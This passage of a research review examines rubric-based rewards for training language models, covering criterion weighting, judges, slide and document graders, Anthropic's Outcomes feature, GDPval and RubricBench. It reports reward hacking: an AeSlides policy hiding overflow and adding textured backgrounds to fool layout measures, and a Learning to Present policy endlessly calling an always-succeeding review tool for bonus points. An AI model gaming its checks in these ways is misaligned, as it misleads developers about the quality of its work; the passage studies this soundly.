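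In one set of training runs on HealthBench, weighting criteria by importance showed no sign of helping. Gunjal and colleagues got a score of 37.2 percent with full rubrics and 38.8 percent without the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional. That gain may be chance, since two runs that the paper describes in nearly the same terms differ by 1.3 points. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent, so the additional criteria apparently helped.

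Removing the criteria for faults made no difference in these runs. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the models that wrote the rubrics were poor at predicting mistakes. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. One of the paper's sample criteria describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks"), while another describes avoiding one (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something). If a judge takes both literally, a program that scores both with the same sign will reward the wrong behavior on one of them.

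Weights can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) measures which kinds of criteria the current policy fails and shifts weight toward them, within limits that preserve the rubric's priorities. In GRPO, a criterion has no effect if every output meets it or if none does, so adding weight to a criterion the policy always fails doesn't help until some outputs meet it.

### Adding up verdicts or asking for one rating

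Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum *explicit aggregation*. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge does the weighing. It reads the output and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, and the program only rescales that rating.

With explicit aggregation, a developer can trace a low reward to the criteria that caused it and change the weights of those criteria. Implicit aggregation gives up most of that control, and its ten-point scale produces more ties. But implicit aggregation did better overall in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who say that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

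When a reward is the sum of scores on separate criteria, points for easy criteria can make up for failure on a vital one. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), if a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same as a reminder to drink water, a policy is likely to learn the reminder first because it is much easier. In the paper's experiments, training on a weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate, as measured by physicians' criteria kept out of training. Having the judge score the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss.

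Adding up the points also treats criteria as independent when some depend on others. For example, a memo that gives the right starting date but wrongly states a four-year period still gets 3 points for the date, although the client would miss the deadline. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this problem by mapping the dependencies between criteria.

Some methods keep the separate verdicts but combine them differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives an output no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. If the two-year period were essential in the example, C's reward would drop to zero despite its advice about an extension. This prevents trade-offs, but the policy again learns nothing if every memo in a group gives the wrong period.

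A milder method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the output satisfies every criterion in it. The lawyer could group the period with its starting date, since the client needs both to work out the deadline. A memo would then earn 8 points for getting both right and nothing for getting only one right. Points from different groups still add up, so a memo can make up for a wrong deadline elsewhere, but it has fewer ways to do so. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes another option, in which each further improvement on one criterion adds less reward, so balanced outputs score higher.

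### Why the judge can be weaker than the expert

Criteria can contain the right answers, which the policy isn't given. The judge can therefore be much less capable than the expert who wrote the criteria, and it needn't be more capable than the policy.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) extends this advantage. The policy answers a technical question from memory, while the judge sees the rubric and the passage of the scientific document that the question came from. The judge can therefore check claims against a passage that the policy can't copy. Hiding the rubric and the passage from the policy also makes training resemble actual use, since a client who asks for a memo will not supply the grading criteria.

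Splitting a grade into several narrow questions should also make it less noisy. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the random error in the total has the variance of a single verdict divided by

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the memo rubric this is 14² / (5² + 3² + 2² + 4²), or about 3.6. Four equal weights would give 4, so uneven weights lose some of the benefit. Errors that the criteria share, such as a judge's bias toward confident prose, don't average out no matter how many criteria there are.

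Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a rubric helps judges of different sizes. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had a model write a worse version of each. Every judge picked the better answer more often when it had the rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. The researchers then used four judges to train the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions:

| Judge | Policy's score with a rubric | Policy's score without one |
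|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |

A 7-billion-parameter judge, no larger than the policy, trained it better with a rubric than GPT-4o-mini did without one. The 14-billion-parameter judge barely benefited from a rubric, though. There is no obvious reason for it to do worse than the smaller judge, so the individual differences are probably not very reliable.

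A rubric helps a weak judge least when a criterion calls for expertise that the judge lacks, such as "distinguishes the leading case convincingly".

### Results of training on rubrics

In three experiments with this kind of training, the clearest gains appeared on tests that used rubrics much like those in training, so the results on other tests are better evidence of what it achieves.

| | Gunjal and colleagues | Bhattarai and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
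|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Training tasks | About 20,000 in medicine and 20,000 in science | About 70,000 questions on technical documents | 321 prompts with detailed instructions |
| Source of the rubrics | GPT-4o and o3-mini, using reference answers | GPT-OSS-120B, using the documents | Experts |
| Judge in training | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3 Flash |
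| Test with rubrics | HealthBench | Held-out questions from the same set | 81 held-out prompts |
| Test without rubrics | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | IFEval |

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, ICLR 2026) compares rubrics with holistic grading. In one baseline, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without criteria. In another, it was also given a reference answer. A third used the same four general criteria, such as concision and correctness, for every question. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and training lasted 300 steps.

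With implicit aggregation, training with rubrics beat training with the plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so 7 percent would take a score of 30 to about 32. Rubric training also beat the judge with a reference answer by a small but consistent margin. The general criteria did poorly because they missed what each question specifically required.

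The HealthBench result comes from the same kind of grading used in training. Physicians wrote the test rubrics and models wrote the training rubrics, but both are checklists for individual questions, and GPT-4o-mini applied both. A policy that had learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also score higher on HealthBench. GPQA-Diamond is a stricter test because its multiple-choice science questions have an answer key. The gain there is smaller, but it is better evidence that the policy improved at something other than satisfying rubrics.

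In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with the physicians' own rubrics scored 34.8 percent. Training with a judge that had a reference answer instead led to a score of 31.7 percent, and training with a judge that had neither led to 23.9 percent. A policy trained to imitate expert answers scored only 20.4 percent. Rubrics therefore added 10.9 points over a judge with neither, but a reference answer alone added 7.8, even though the test favored rubrics. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge expert information in any form.

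The scientific-document experiment, which Bhattarai and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, used far more questions. A model wrote about 100,000 questions from documents collected by the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information, with five to ten weighted criteria for each. The researchers trained the policy on 70 percent of the questions. At each step, the policy wrote 32 answers to each of 64 questions, and the judge could give partial credit on every criterion.

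On held-out questions, the original model earned 26.1 percent of the available points. A version trained to imitate answers drawn from the same documents earned 41.8 percent, and the version trained on rubrics earned 71.7 percent. The same judge was used in training and testing, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out that the model learned to exploit it. They had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of people or other judges.

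The other tests score answers against a key, and the gains there were much smaller:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH, competition problems | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main, graduate-level science | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of it | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The original model did no better than guessing on the four-option science questions, so part of its seemingly large improvement could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. On the Diamond questions, the trained model got 16 more right out of 198. The researchers ran the experiment only once. They also didn't give these tests to the model that had learned by imitation, so it's unknown whether the documents alone would have helped as much as the rubrics did.

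Rao and Callison-Burch's run is the smallest of the three, and the only one whose main training rubrics came from experts. Each prompt gave the policy several instructions to follow at once and came with about seven yes-or-no criteria. After 25 training steps, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Answers also became a third shorter, so the scores did not rise because the policy wrote more.

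The researchers chose that checkpoint as the best of ten using the same 81 prompts, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the next two. By step 45, the validation score had dropped to 0.629, well below where it started, so using the final checkpoint instead of the best one would have made the model worse by the rubric's own measure.

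When a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new answers from the original model and the best trained model, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and could easily have been due to chance. The number of answers that met every criterion rose only from 25 to 26. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, eight of nine instruction types scored the same or better, but the overall gain was not statistically significant.

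## Rubrics and automatic checks for documents and slides

Most of the graders described so far read plain text. Clients and colleagues usually receive a Word file, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, which is harder to grade because the reader sees a rendered version of what the model writes.

A language model makes a slide by writing markup or code that describes it, such as HTML (the language of web pages) or a Python script that builds a PowerPoint file. Another program then turns this into a page. Suppose the code puts a 40-word sentence into a box three centimetres high. The code is valid, but whether the sentence fits depends on the font, its size and where the lines break. A model that only rereads its code would have to work this out without seeing the page.

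The faults can be obvious to a person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, found stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made. The squares disappeared when the instructions told the model to avoid unusual characters and check its pages as images.

Quality in documents and slides also combines several things, including correct content, clear structure, tidy layout and suitability for the audience, and different graders are suited to judging different ones.

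### A rubric for a client deck

Suppose a furniture retailer asks a consultant for a ten-slide deck advising its board on whether to close its 14 weakest stores, which together lose $4.2 million a year. The retailer supplies a spreadsheet of accounts and leases.

Five of the 14 stores together lose $1.6 million a year, and their leases are about to end. The other nine lose $2.6 million, but the retailer must pay their rent of $3.0 million a year until 2030 even if they close, so closing them would cost more than keeping them open. Closing all 14 would save $1.2 million a year, and closing only the five would save $1.6 million.

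A rubric for the deck might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| The deck has ten slides | +2 | Program |
| The total loss shown matches the spreadsheet, $4.2 million | +5 | Program |
| Text runs outside its box or off the slide | −4 | Program |
| One element covers part of another | −4 | Program |
| Each chart supports the title of its slide | +4 | Judge, from the rendered image |
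| Every chart label is legible at normal size | +3 | Judge, from the rendered image |
| Recommends closing the five stores and keeping the nine open for now | +10 | Judge, with a specialist's criterion |
| Warns that rent on the nine continues until 2030 | +8 | Judge, with a specialist's criterion |
| Gives a recommendation on the first slide after the title | +5 | Judge, with a specialist's criterion |

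A program can count slides, add up a spreadsheet column and measure where each element ends up on the page. Even these checks need care, because the program has to treat "$4.2 million" and "4,200,000" as the same number, and it will miss a total inside a picture if it reads only text.

Checking the criteria for the rendered image requires a model that accepts images. Anyone who has sat through many presentations could write these criteria, and they apply to almost any deck, so a developer pays for them only once.

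Unlike the others, the last three criteria had to be written by someone who knew what this board needs. A model judge can apply them easily because they contain the answer, but a person with experience of store closures had to look at the leases and work out how they affect the savings. A tidy deck that recommends closing all 14 stores "to save $4.2 million" could pass every check made by a program or from the image. If it also gives its recommendation early, it earns 27 of 45 points under the formula in the previous section, even though closing all 14 stores would leave the client $400,000 a year worse off than closing five.

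### Training on layout measures

How much can the program's part of such a rubric achieve by itself? Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, tested this on GLM-4.7-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, where several of the researchers work. The policy received a request, background material and the slides so far, and wrote the next slide in HTML. A browser rendered the slide, and programs measured four things:

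1. Aspect ratio. A slide should be 16 units wide for every 9 high. The program opens the page in a window only 10 pixels high, reads how tall the content really is, and enlarges the window to fit. A slide with too much on it comes out too tall.
2. Empty space. The program converts the slide to grey and measures how much the brightness varies around each point, within a rectangle of 201 by 151 pixels. Areas with almost no variation count as empty, apart from the margins.
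3. Collisions. The program looks for elements that overlap, stick out of their container or run off the slide. It ignores harmless cases such as watermarks.
4. Balance. The program finds the visual centre of the content and measures its distance from the centre of the slide.

The formula for balance is

d = √((Δx / 0.05)² + (Δy / 0.15)²)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances as fractions of the slide's width and height. If the content sits a tenth of the slide too far to the right, d is 2. If it sits a tenth too low, d is only 0.67, because people notice a sideways imbalance more.

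Pan and colleagues compared these measures with the judgments of six people experienced in slide design. The programs scored an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.89 on the four faults (0.5 is chance). GPT-5.2, given the rendered slides, scored between 0.56 and 0.77. It rated the aspect ratio as acceptable for nearly every slide, including slides that were almost square.

For training, each measure became a score between 0 and 1, and a slide that failed to render got 0 overall. The policy wrote eight versions of each slide. The researchers calculated an advantage for each measure and then added the advantages, whereas GRPO normally adds the scores before calculating advantages. They did this so that a measure with widely spread scores could not dominate the others. Training used about 5,000 prompts, once each.

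The table compares the result with other methods and models. The aspect ratio counts as correct if it is within 5 percent of 16:9. People with slide-design experience rated the slides without knowing which model had made them.

| Method or model | Right aspect ratio | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 36% | 3.31 |
| The same model with repeated self-revision | 41% | 3.11 |
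| Trained with GPT-5-mini judging the HTML | 64% | 3.31 |
| Trained with GPT-5-mini judging the image | 45% | 3.35 |
| Trained with the four layout measures | 85% | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 3.08 |

Training on the layout measures also reduced empty space by 44 percent, collisions by 43 percent and imbalance by 28 percent. The human ratings are better evidence, because the policy was trained on exactly these measures, and they rose by a modest 0.25. The trained model nearly tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5, winning 52 percent of comparisons, though it is much smaller than one would expect of a competitive model. The raters judged layout, so their scores don't show whether the slides were accurate or persuasive.

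In further runs, the researchers left one measure at a time out of the reward. The last column shows what happened to the omitted measure. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Measure | Before training | All four rewarded | This one left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aspect ratio | 36% | 85% | 39% |
| Empty space | 0.059 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| Collisions | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.200 |
| Imbalance | 1.545 | 1.111 | 2.289 |

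Three of the four got worse than before training. The argument's first premise is that training improves only what the grader can rank, and here the qualities the grader ignored often deteriorated. A reward for layout alone could likewise damage a deck's content. Pan and colleagues limited this risk by penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model, which had already learned from many good slides. They leave the amount of content, colours, choice of images and fit with the user's request to future work.

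That penalty also mattered for layout. Without it, the policy got the aspect ratio right 95 percent of the time, left almost no empty space, and scored higher on its own reward than any other run in the study. It did this by dropping most of its earlier designs and filling in a few safe templates.

The policy also found ways to exploit the program. It used styling commands that hide whatever doesn't fit, so that an overfull slide had the right shape, and it added textured backgrounds so that the program measured empty areas as filled. When the researchers explicitly penalized these tricks, the policy quickly abandoned whole types of layout. Changing the measurement worked better. The program now removes those commands and background images before it measures anything. The researchers could make these repairs because they could read the program and see which part the policy had exploited.

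Researchers can't inspect a model judge's workings in this way, and Pan and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited GPT-5-mini as well. Their evidence is weak. GPT-5-mini scored slides from the policy trained on its own judgments slightly higher than slides from a simpler version of the layout training (4.75 against 4.73), while people slightly preferred the slides from the layout training. A better-supported problem is that GPT-5-mini gave all eight versions of a slide the same score in about 30 percent of groups, so the policy learned nothing from those groups. With the layout measures, this happened in 0.14 percent of groups.

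Self-revision did worst. The researchers used DeepPresenter, a system that looks at the rendered slides and can revise them up to ten times. It stopped after one round about 70 percent of the time because the model inspecting the slides approved them despite visible faults. GLM-4.7-Flash can't process images, so a related model inspected the slides, and a stronger model might have done better.

### Recovering the brief from the slides

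A slide can be perfectly balanced and say nothing. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, propose a reward for whether a deck communicates its purpose. A model sees only the finished deck and guesses the brief behind it. The score is

0.40 · topic + 0.25 · audience + 0.15 · number of slides + 0.20 · themes

where each part runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the guess matches the real brief. Suppose a model looks at the furniture retailer's deck and gets the topic and the number of slides right, but only half of the themes, and thinks the deck is for store managers instead of the board. The score is 0.40 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.10, or 0.65.

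This is a clever way to reward communication without a specialist, because the brief already exists. A deck that strays from its topic will score badly. But a deck that recommends closing all 14 stores can score as well as one that recommends closing five, because both make the topic equally clear. A policy could also raise its score by printing the brief on the title slide.

Recovering the brief accounts for 20 percent of the reward. Programs that check the slides' structure and whether they render account for 30 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings of the HTML and the rendered image count for 15 percent each. The remaining 20 percent is for content, measured mostly by how often the slides mention the topic, how much they overlap with the research the policy collected, and whether they follow the policy's outline.

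The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which could search the web, write an outline, and create and edit slides. On 48 business briefs, training raised its average score from 0.544 to 0.724, compared with 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. The trained policy finished 46 of the decks, up from 34 before training.

Finishing more decks seems to explain the entire gain. The rendering scores almost exactly match the share of decks finished, which suggests that an unfinished deck earned about zero. If so, finished decks averaged 0.77 before training and 0.76 after. The untrained model may have finished only the easier briefs, which would hide some improvement. Still, the results show that the policy learned to use its tools reliably, but they are not evidence that it learned to make better presentations.

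The policy lost even this with longer training. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam used the checkpoint from step 200 of a 1,000-step run. One of the policy's tools reviewed the deck without changing it, always reported success, and earned a bonus of 0.01 each time, whereas an attempt to create a slide could fail and lose points. By step 300 the policy took two useful actions and then called the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called the tool in all 35 turns and made no slides.

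Meanwhile, the training reward had risen from about −1 to nearly 0, so that curve alone would have suggested steady progress. The researchers blame the bonus, the lack of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the use of only two attempts per prompt. With two attempts, one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference between them.

### Learning style from comparisons

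For the look of a document, developers may not need written criteria at all. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DocReward*, a project with Microsoft, trained a preference model on pairs of Word documents that contain the same text and differ only in their formatting. A document's score therefore can't depend on how well somebody wrote it. The researchers built the pairs like this:

1. They collected documents that people had made, from government collections and the web, and kept those that GPT-5 rated above 8 out of 10 for structure and style.
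2. They extracted the text and had several language models build new documents from it. Some of the models then revised the formatting after seeing the original.
3. They paired different versions of the same document. The human-made original always counted as better than a model's version.
4. For pairs of two model-made versions, a language model chose the better one with the original beside it for reference.

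This produced about 117,000 pairs with very little labelling by people. The human judgment comes mainly from whoever chose the documents' margins, headings and fonts. Experts agreed with 92.5 percent of a sample of 120 choices made by the language model.

DocReward picked the preferred document in 82.3 percent of 1,443 pairs that people had ranked. GPT-5 did so in 67.7 percent when it scored each document separately, and 68.9 percent when it was given both together. Some of these pairs include a human-made original, so DocReward may have gained an advantage by recognising human work instead of good formatting.

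Another experiment avoids this problem because an agent produced all the candidates. Each grader picked one of several versions of a document, and people compared the picks. DocReward's choice won 60.8 percent of its comparisons and lost 16.9 percent, while GPT-5's won 37.7 percent and lost 40.0 percent. DocReward therefore seems to have learned something about formatting that GPT-5 misses.

Liu and colleagues also used DocReward for reinforcement learning. The policy, a small Qwen coding model, received plain text and wrote code that turned it into a Word document. One part of the reward measured whether the document preserved the text, and the policy earned points from DocReward only if the text was largely intact. Without this condition, the policy could have made a page more attractive by deleting text.

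The text check alone raised the share of attempts that produced a document from 30 to 98 percent, and adding DocReward, a preference model, raised it to 100 percent. DocReward also made the documents look better. When people ranked the documents from six systems, the small model's average rank improved from 4.58 to 4.06 with the text check and to 2.84 with DocReward added.

Formatting is a narrow exception to the idea that experts must write rubrics. Anyone can collect millions of well-formatted files, and a model can take the text out and put it back. Nobody can separate a deck's recommendation from its content in this way. A company with its own house style would also have to supply examples or write the style down.

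### Rubrics at the time of use

A user can also apply a rubric to a single file without training anything. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) opened a feature called Outcomes to developers who build agents on its models. It works like this:

1. The user describes the file they want and writes a rubric for it.
2. An agent makes the file.
3. A separate grader checks the file against each criterion. It starts with a fresh context, so it sees the file and the rubric but none of the agent's reasoning.
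4. If the file fails any criterion, the agent receives an explanation and tries again.

According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the loop ends after three rounds by default, and users can allow up to 20. The agent revises its work during the loop, but the model isn't trained. Its weights stay the same, so nothing learned from the rubric carries over to the next user's agent.

In Anthropic's internal tests, Outcomes raised task success by 8.4 percent for Word files and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or explain how Anthropic judged success. If the final grade used the same rubric as the revisions, some of the gain would come simply from telling the agent the criteria, as in RefineBench.

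A worked example in *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows where the improvement comes from. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The task listed seven topics, and the rubric defined what counted as covering each one.

The first draft failed two of the rubric's criteria. It discussed demand charges, the fees utilities charge for peak power use, without giving a figure. It also cited a news article for one charging company's losses, though the rubric required a quarterly or annual report filed with the US financial regulator. The agent added a figure and cited a document from the regulator's website, but the grader rejected the document because it was a press release the company had filed there. In the third draft, the agent cited the proper filing, and the grader approved the brief. The run took 13 minutes.

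The grader was the same model as the writer and had the same tools. Its advantages were a fresh start and a precise rubric. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with a vague rubric tends to approve everything. A grader told only to check that a brief "covers demand charges" will pass the brief once it finds a paragraph on the subject. A criterion that requires a dollar figure or a percentage makes the grader look for one.

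The person who wrote this rubric knew that a press release and an audited annual report are not equally good evidence, a distinction that appeared nowhere in the task. Some of Anthropic's own sample criteria are vaguer, such as whether the growth assumptions in a company valuation are "explicitly stated and reasonable". For users who have no rubric, Anthropic suggests giving Claude a good example and having it turn the example's strengths into criteria.

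### How professionals judge finished files

None of these experiments asked working professionals whether they would accept the file. GDPval comes closest to doing so. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and people with an average of 14 years' experience built them from their own work. The outputs are spreadsheets, slide decks, reports, drawings and other files.

For 220 of the tasks, graders from the same occupation compared a model's file with a human expert's. They received the original request and the unlabelled files but no rubric, then ranked the files and explained their choices. A comparison took more than an hour on average, which is far too slow for a training reward.

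Two professionals often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues count full agreement as 1, a tie against a clear preference as one half, and opposite verdicts as 0. Agreement between experts averaged 71 percent on this scale, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would give if nobody chose a tie and both verdicts were equally common. One expert's preference is therefore a noisy signal, and a grader trained to reproduce it would learn some of the noise.

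The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, nearly as often as a second expert did. It agreed with people less often when it judged the more capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. A company that trained its next model with such a grader would run into this bias. The grader also lacked some fonts, so some files rendered differently for it than for a person. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably.

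The experts' explanations show that files can fail in very different ways. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and at calculations, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing files, they rated about 29 percent of them bad or worse, but in 23 percent of cases they preferred GPT-5's file.

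Patwardhan and colleagues tried to fix GPT-5's formatting by instructing it to turn every page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, run its own program checks, and start again if it found a fault. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its files rose from 15 to 97 percent, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent. GPT-5 still delivered broken slides after inspecting them, much as the vision models in the AeSlides study approved slides that people found faulty.

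Newer models score much higher on GDPval. When it launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model, and its files won or tied against the human expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called odd.

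On tasks like these, a strong model's file is usually at least as good as a professional's. The tasks come with unusually complete instructions, though. The furniture retailer's board, for example, would probably not have mentioned the leases. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length, leaving out where to find the data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

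Beating a colleague's file is also easier than meeting every requirement. In GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, models answer professional questions about 100 long PDFs. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets all of its criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2.

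The test covers reading documents, not making them, and its strictness exaggerates the failures. Each PDF has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would meet all of them on only about a third of the PDFs. Human experts might not pass every PDF either. But such a rubric can still distinguish the best models' work from perfect work, even though side-by-side comparisons mostly no longer distinguish it from people's.

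### What laboratories disclose about training

The rise from 48 to 85 percent in well under a year must owe something to training, but the leading labs explain very little about that training. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's polished documents, spreadsheets and presentations partly to "targeted training for professional environments", in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* adds that the model is better at following a company's templates and design standards. OpenAI does not describe the graders or the training files in either account, or say whether specialists wrote criteria for the graders. Anthropic's pages on Outcomes explain how a grader works for customers but do not discuss how the company trains its models to make files.

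AeSlides is a partial exception. People at Z.ai published the measures, data and code they used on one of the company's own models, but the paper covers only the layout of single slides. For harder work, such as noticing that a lease makes a closure pointless, nobody outside these companies can tell how much of the improvement came from expert-written rubrics, how much from other rewards, and how much from more capable starting models.

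## Whether models can write the rubrics themselves

The fifth premise is that models do not yet write rubrics as well as experts do. If it is false, developers could save the ten hours or more that an expert may spend on a single task. Many developers already use model-written rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues and Bhattarai and colleagues did in their training experiments. But in both cases the model had a reference answer or a source document to work from, which makes writing a rubric easier than having only the user's request.

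Suppose a client describes a defective product and asks a lawyer for advice without mentioning deadlines. If the model being trained leaves the limitation period out of its memo, it may also leave it out of a rubric it writes from the same request, and a judge that follows the rubric won't penalize the omission. But a model may be able to list what a good memo needs even if it can't reliably write one.

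### Judges with their own rubrics and with human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares human-written and model-written rubrics. Its benchmark contains 1,147 requests in chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety, each with two answers. A judge has to pick the answer that people had already marked as better, so guessing would be right half the time.

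Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the criteria the annotators agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six items, some of which cover things the request doesn't state. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes. The nine people on the annotation team were practitioners in the relevant fields or doctoral students in computer science and related subjects.

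Each judge chose between the answers without a rubric, then with one it had written from the request, and then with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
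| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each improved by only 3.1 points when they wrote their own rubrics. With human-written rubrics, they improved by a further 28.3 and 22.1 points, respectively. GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest judge, did better with a human rubric than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

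More computation didn't close the gap between the models' rubrics and human ones. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57 percent however many it used. Having the models revise their rubrics changed the results by at most one percentage point. But with two random criteria from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent, and with eight it reached 85.3 percent. The models' rubrics therefore seem to have the wrong criteria rather than too few.

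Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria generated by five published methods with the human ones. The methods recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, and the one that recovered the most starts from general criteria that people chose. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. They call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a rubric of five criteria can easily leave out a sensible one. Missing the human criteria is a more serious failure, given how much those criteria helped the judges.

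### Taking the request at its word

One request in the benchmark is for Java code that translates SQL database queries into the form used by MongoDB, a different kind of database. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires an answer to say so, define which queries it supports, and include code for those. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle all the cases and to use a particular software library that the user never mentioned.

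One of the two answers presented a partial converter as complete. The other explained the problem and offered a converter for a limited set of queries. People preferred the second, while the judge with the model-written rubric preferred the first. A policy trained with that rubric would learn to claim that its code is complete.

Another user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so assuming a rate of 3 percent scores higher than asking for one.

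Both requests call for a criterion that goes against their literal wording. So do many safety requests, where the right answer is to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3 percent of these with its own rubrics and 91.3 percent with human ones. Model-written rubrics came closest to human ones on instruction following, where users tend to state their requirements in the request. The figures there were 74.2 percent with the model's rubrics and 85.5 percent with human ones.

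The prompt may have encouraged this literalness. The one that apparently produced the figures in the table tells the model to specialise in instruction following and to break the request down into all its constraints. It mentions implied tasks, but not the possibility that a request is impossible or needs clarifying. A prompt that told the model to check first whether the request made sense might have produced better rubrics.

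### What remains wrong with human rubrics

Even with human rubrics, the better judges picked the wrong answer for about one pair in six. Some judges noted that an answer failed an essential criterion and then chose it anyway because it explained things better. One judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although two of the criteria were essential and neither answer met both. Sometimes both answers met every criterion, and the judge made up a tiebreaker.

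To separate the quality of a rubric from the skill of its reader, Zhang and colleagues had people judge 100 of the pairs:

| Who judged | With human rubrics | With rubrics written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

People applied both kinds of rubric better than Gemini did, but with Gemini's rubrics they still chose wrongly on 39 of the 100 pairs. A better judge would therefore recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to a poor rubric.

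### How far the gap generalises

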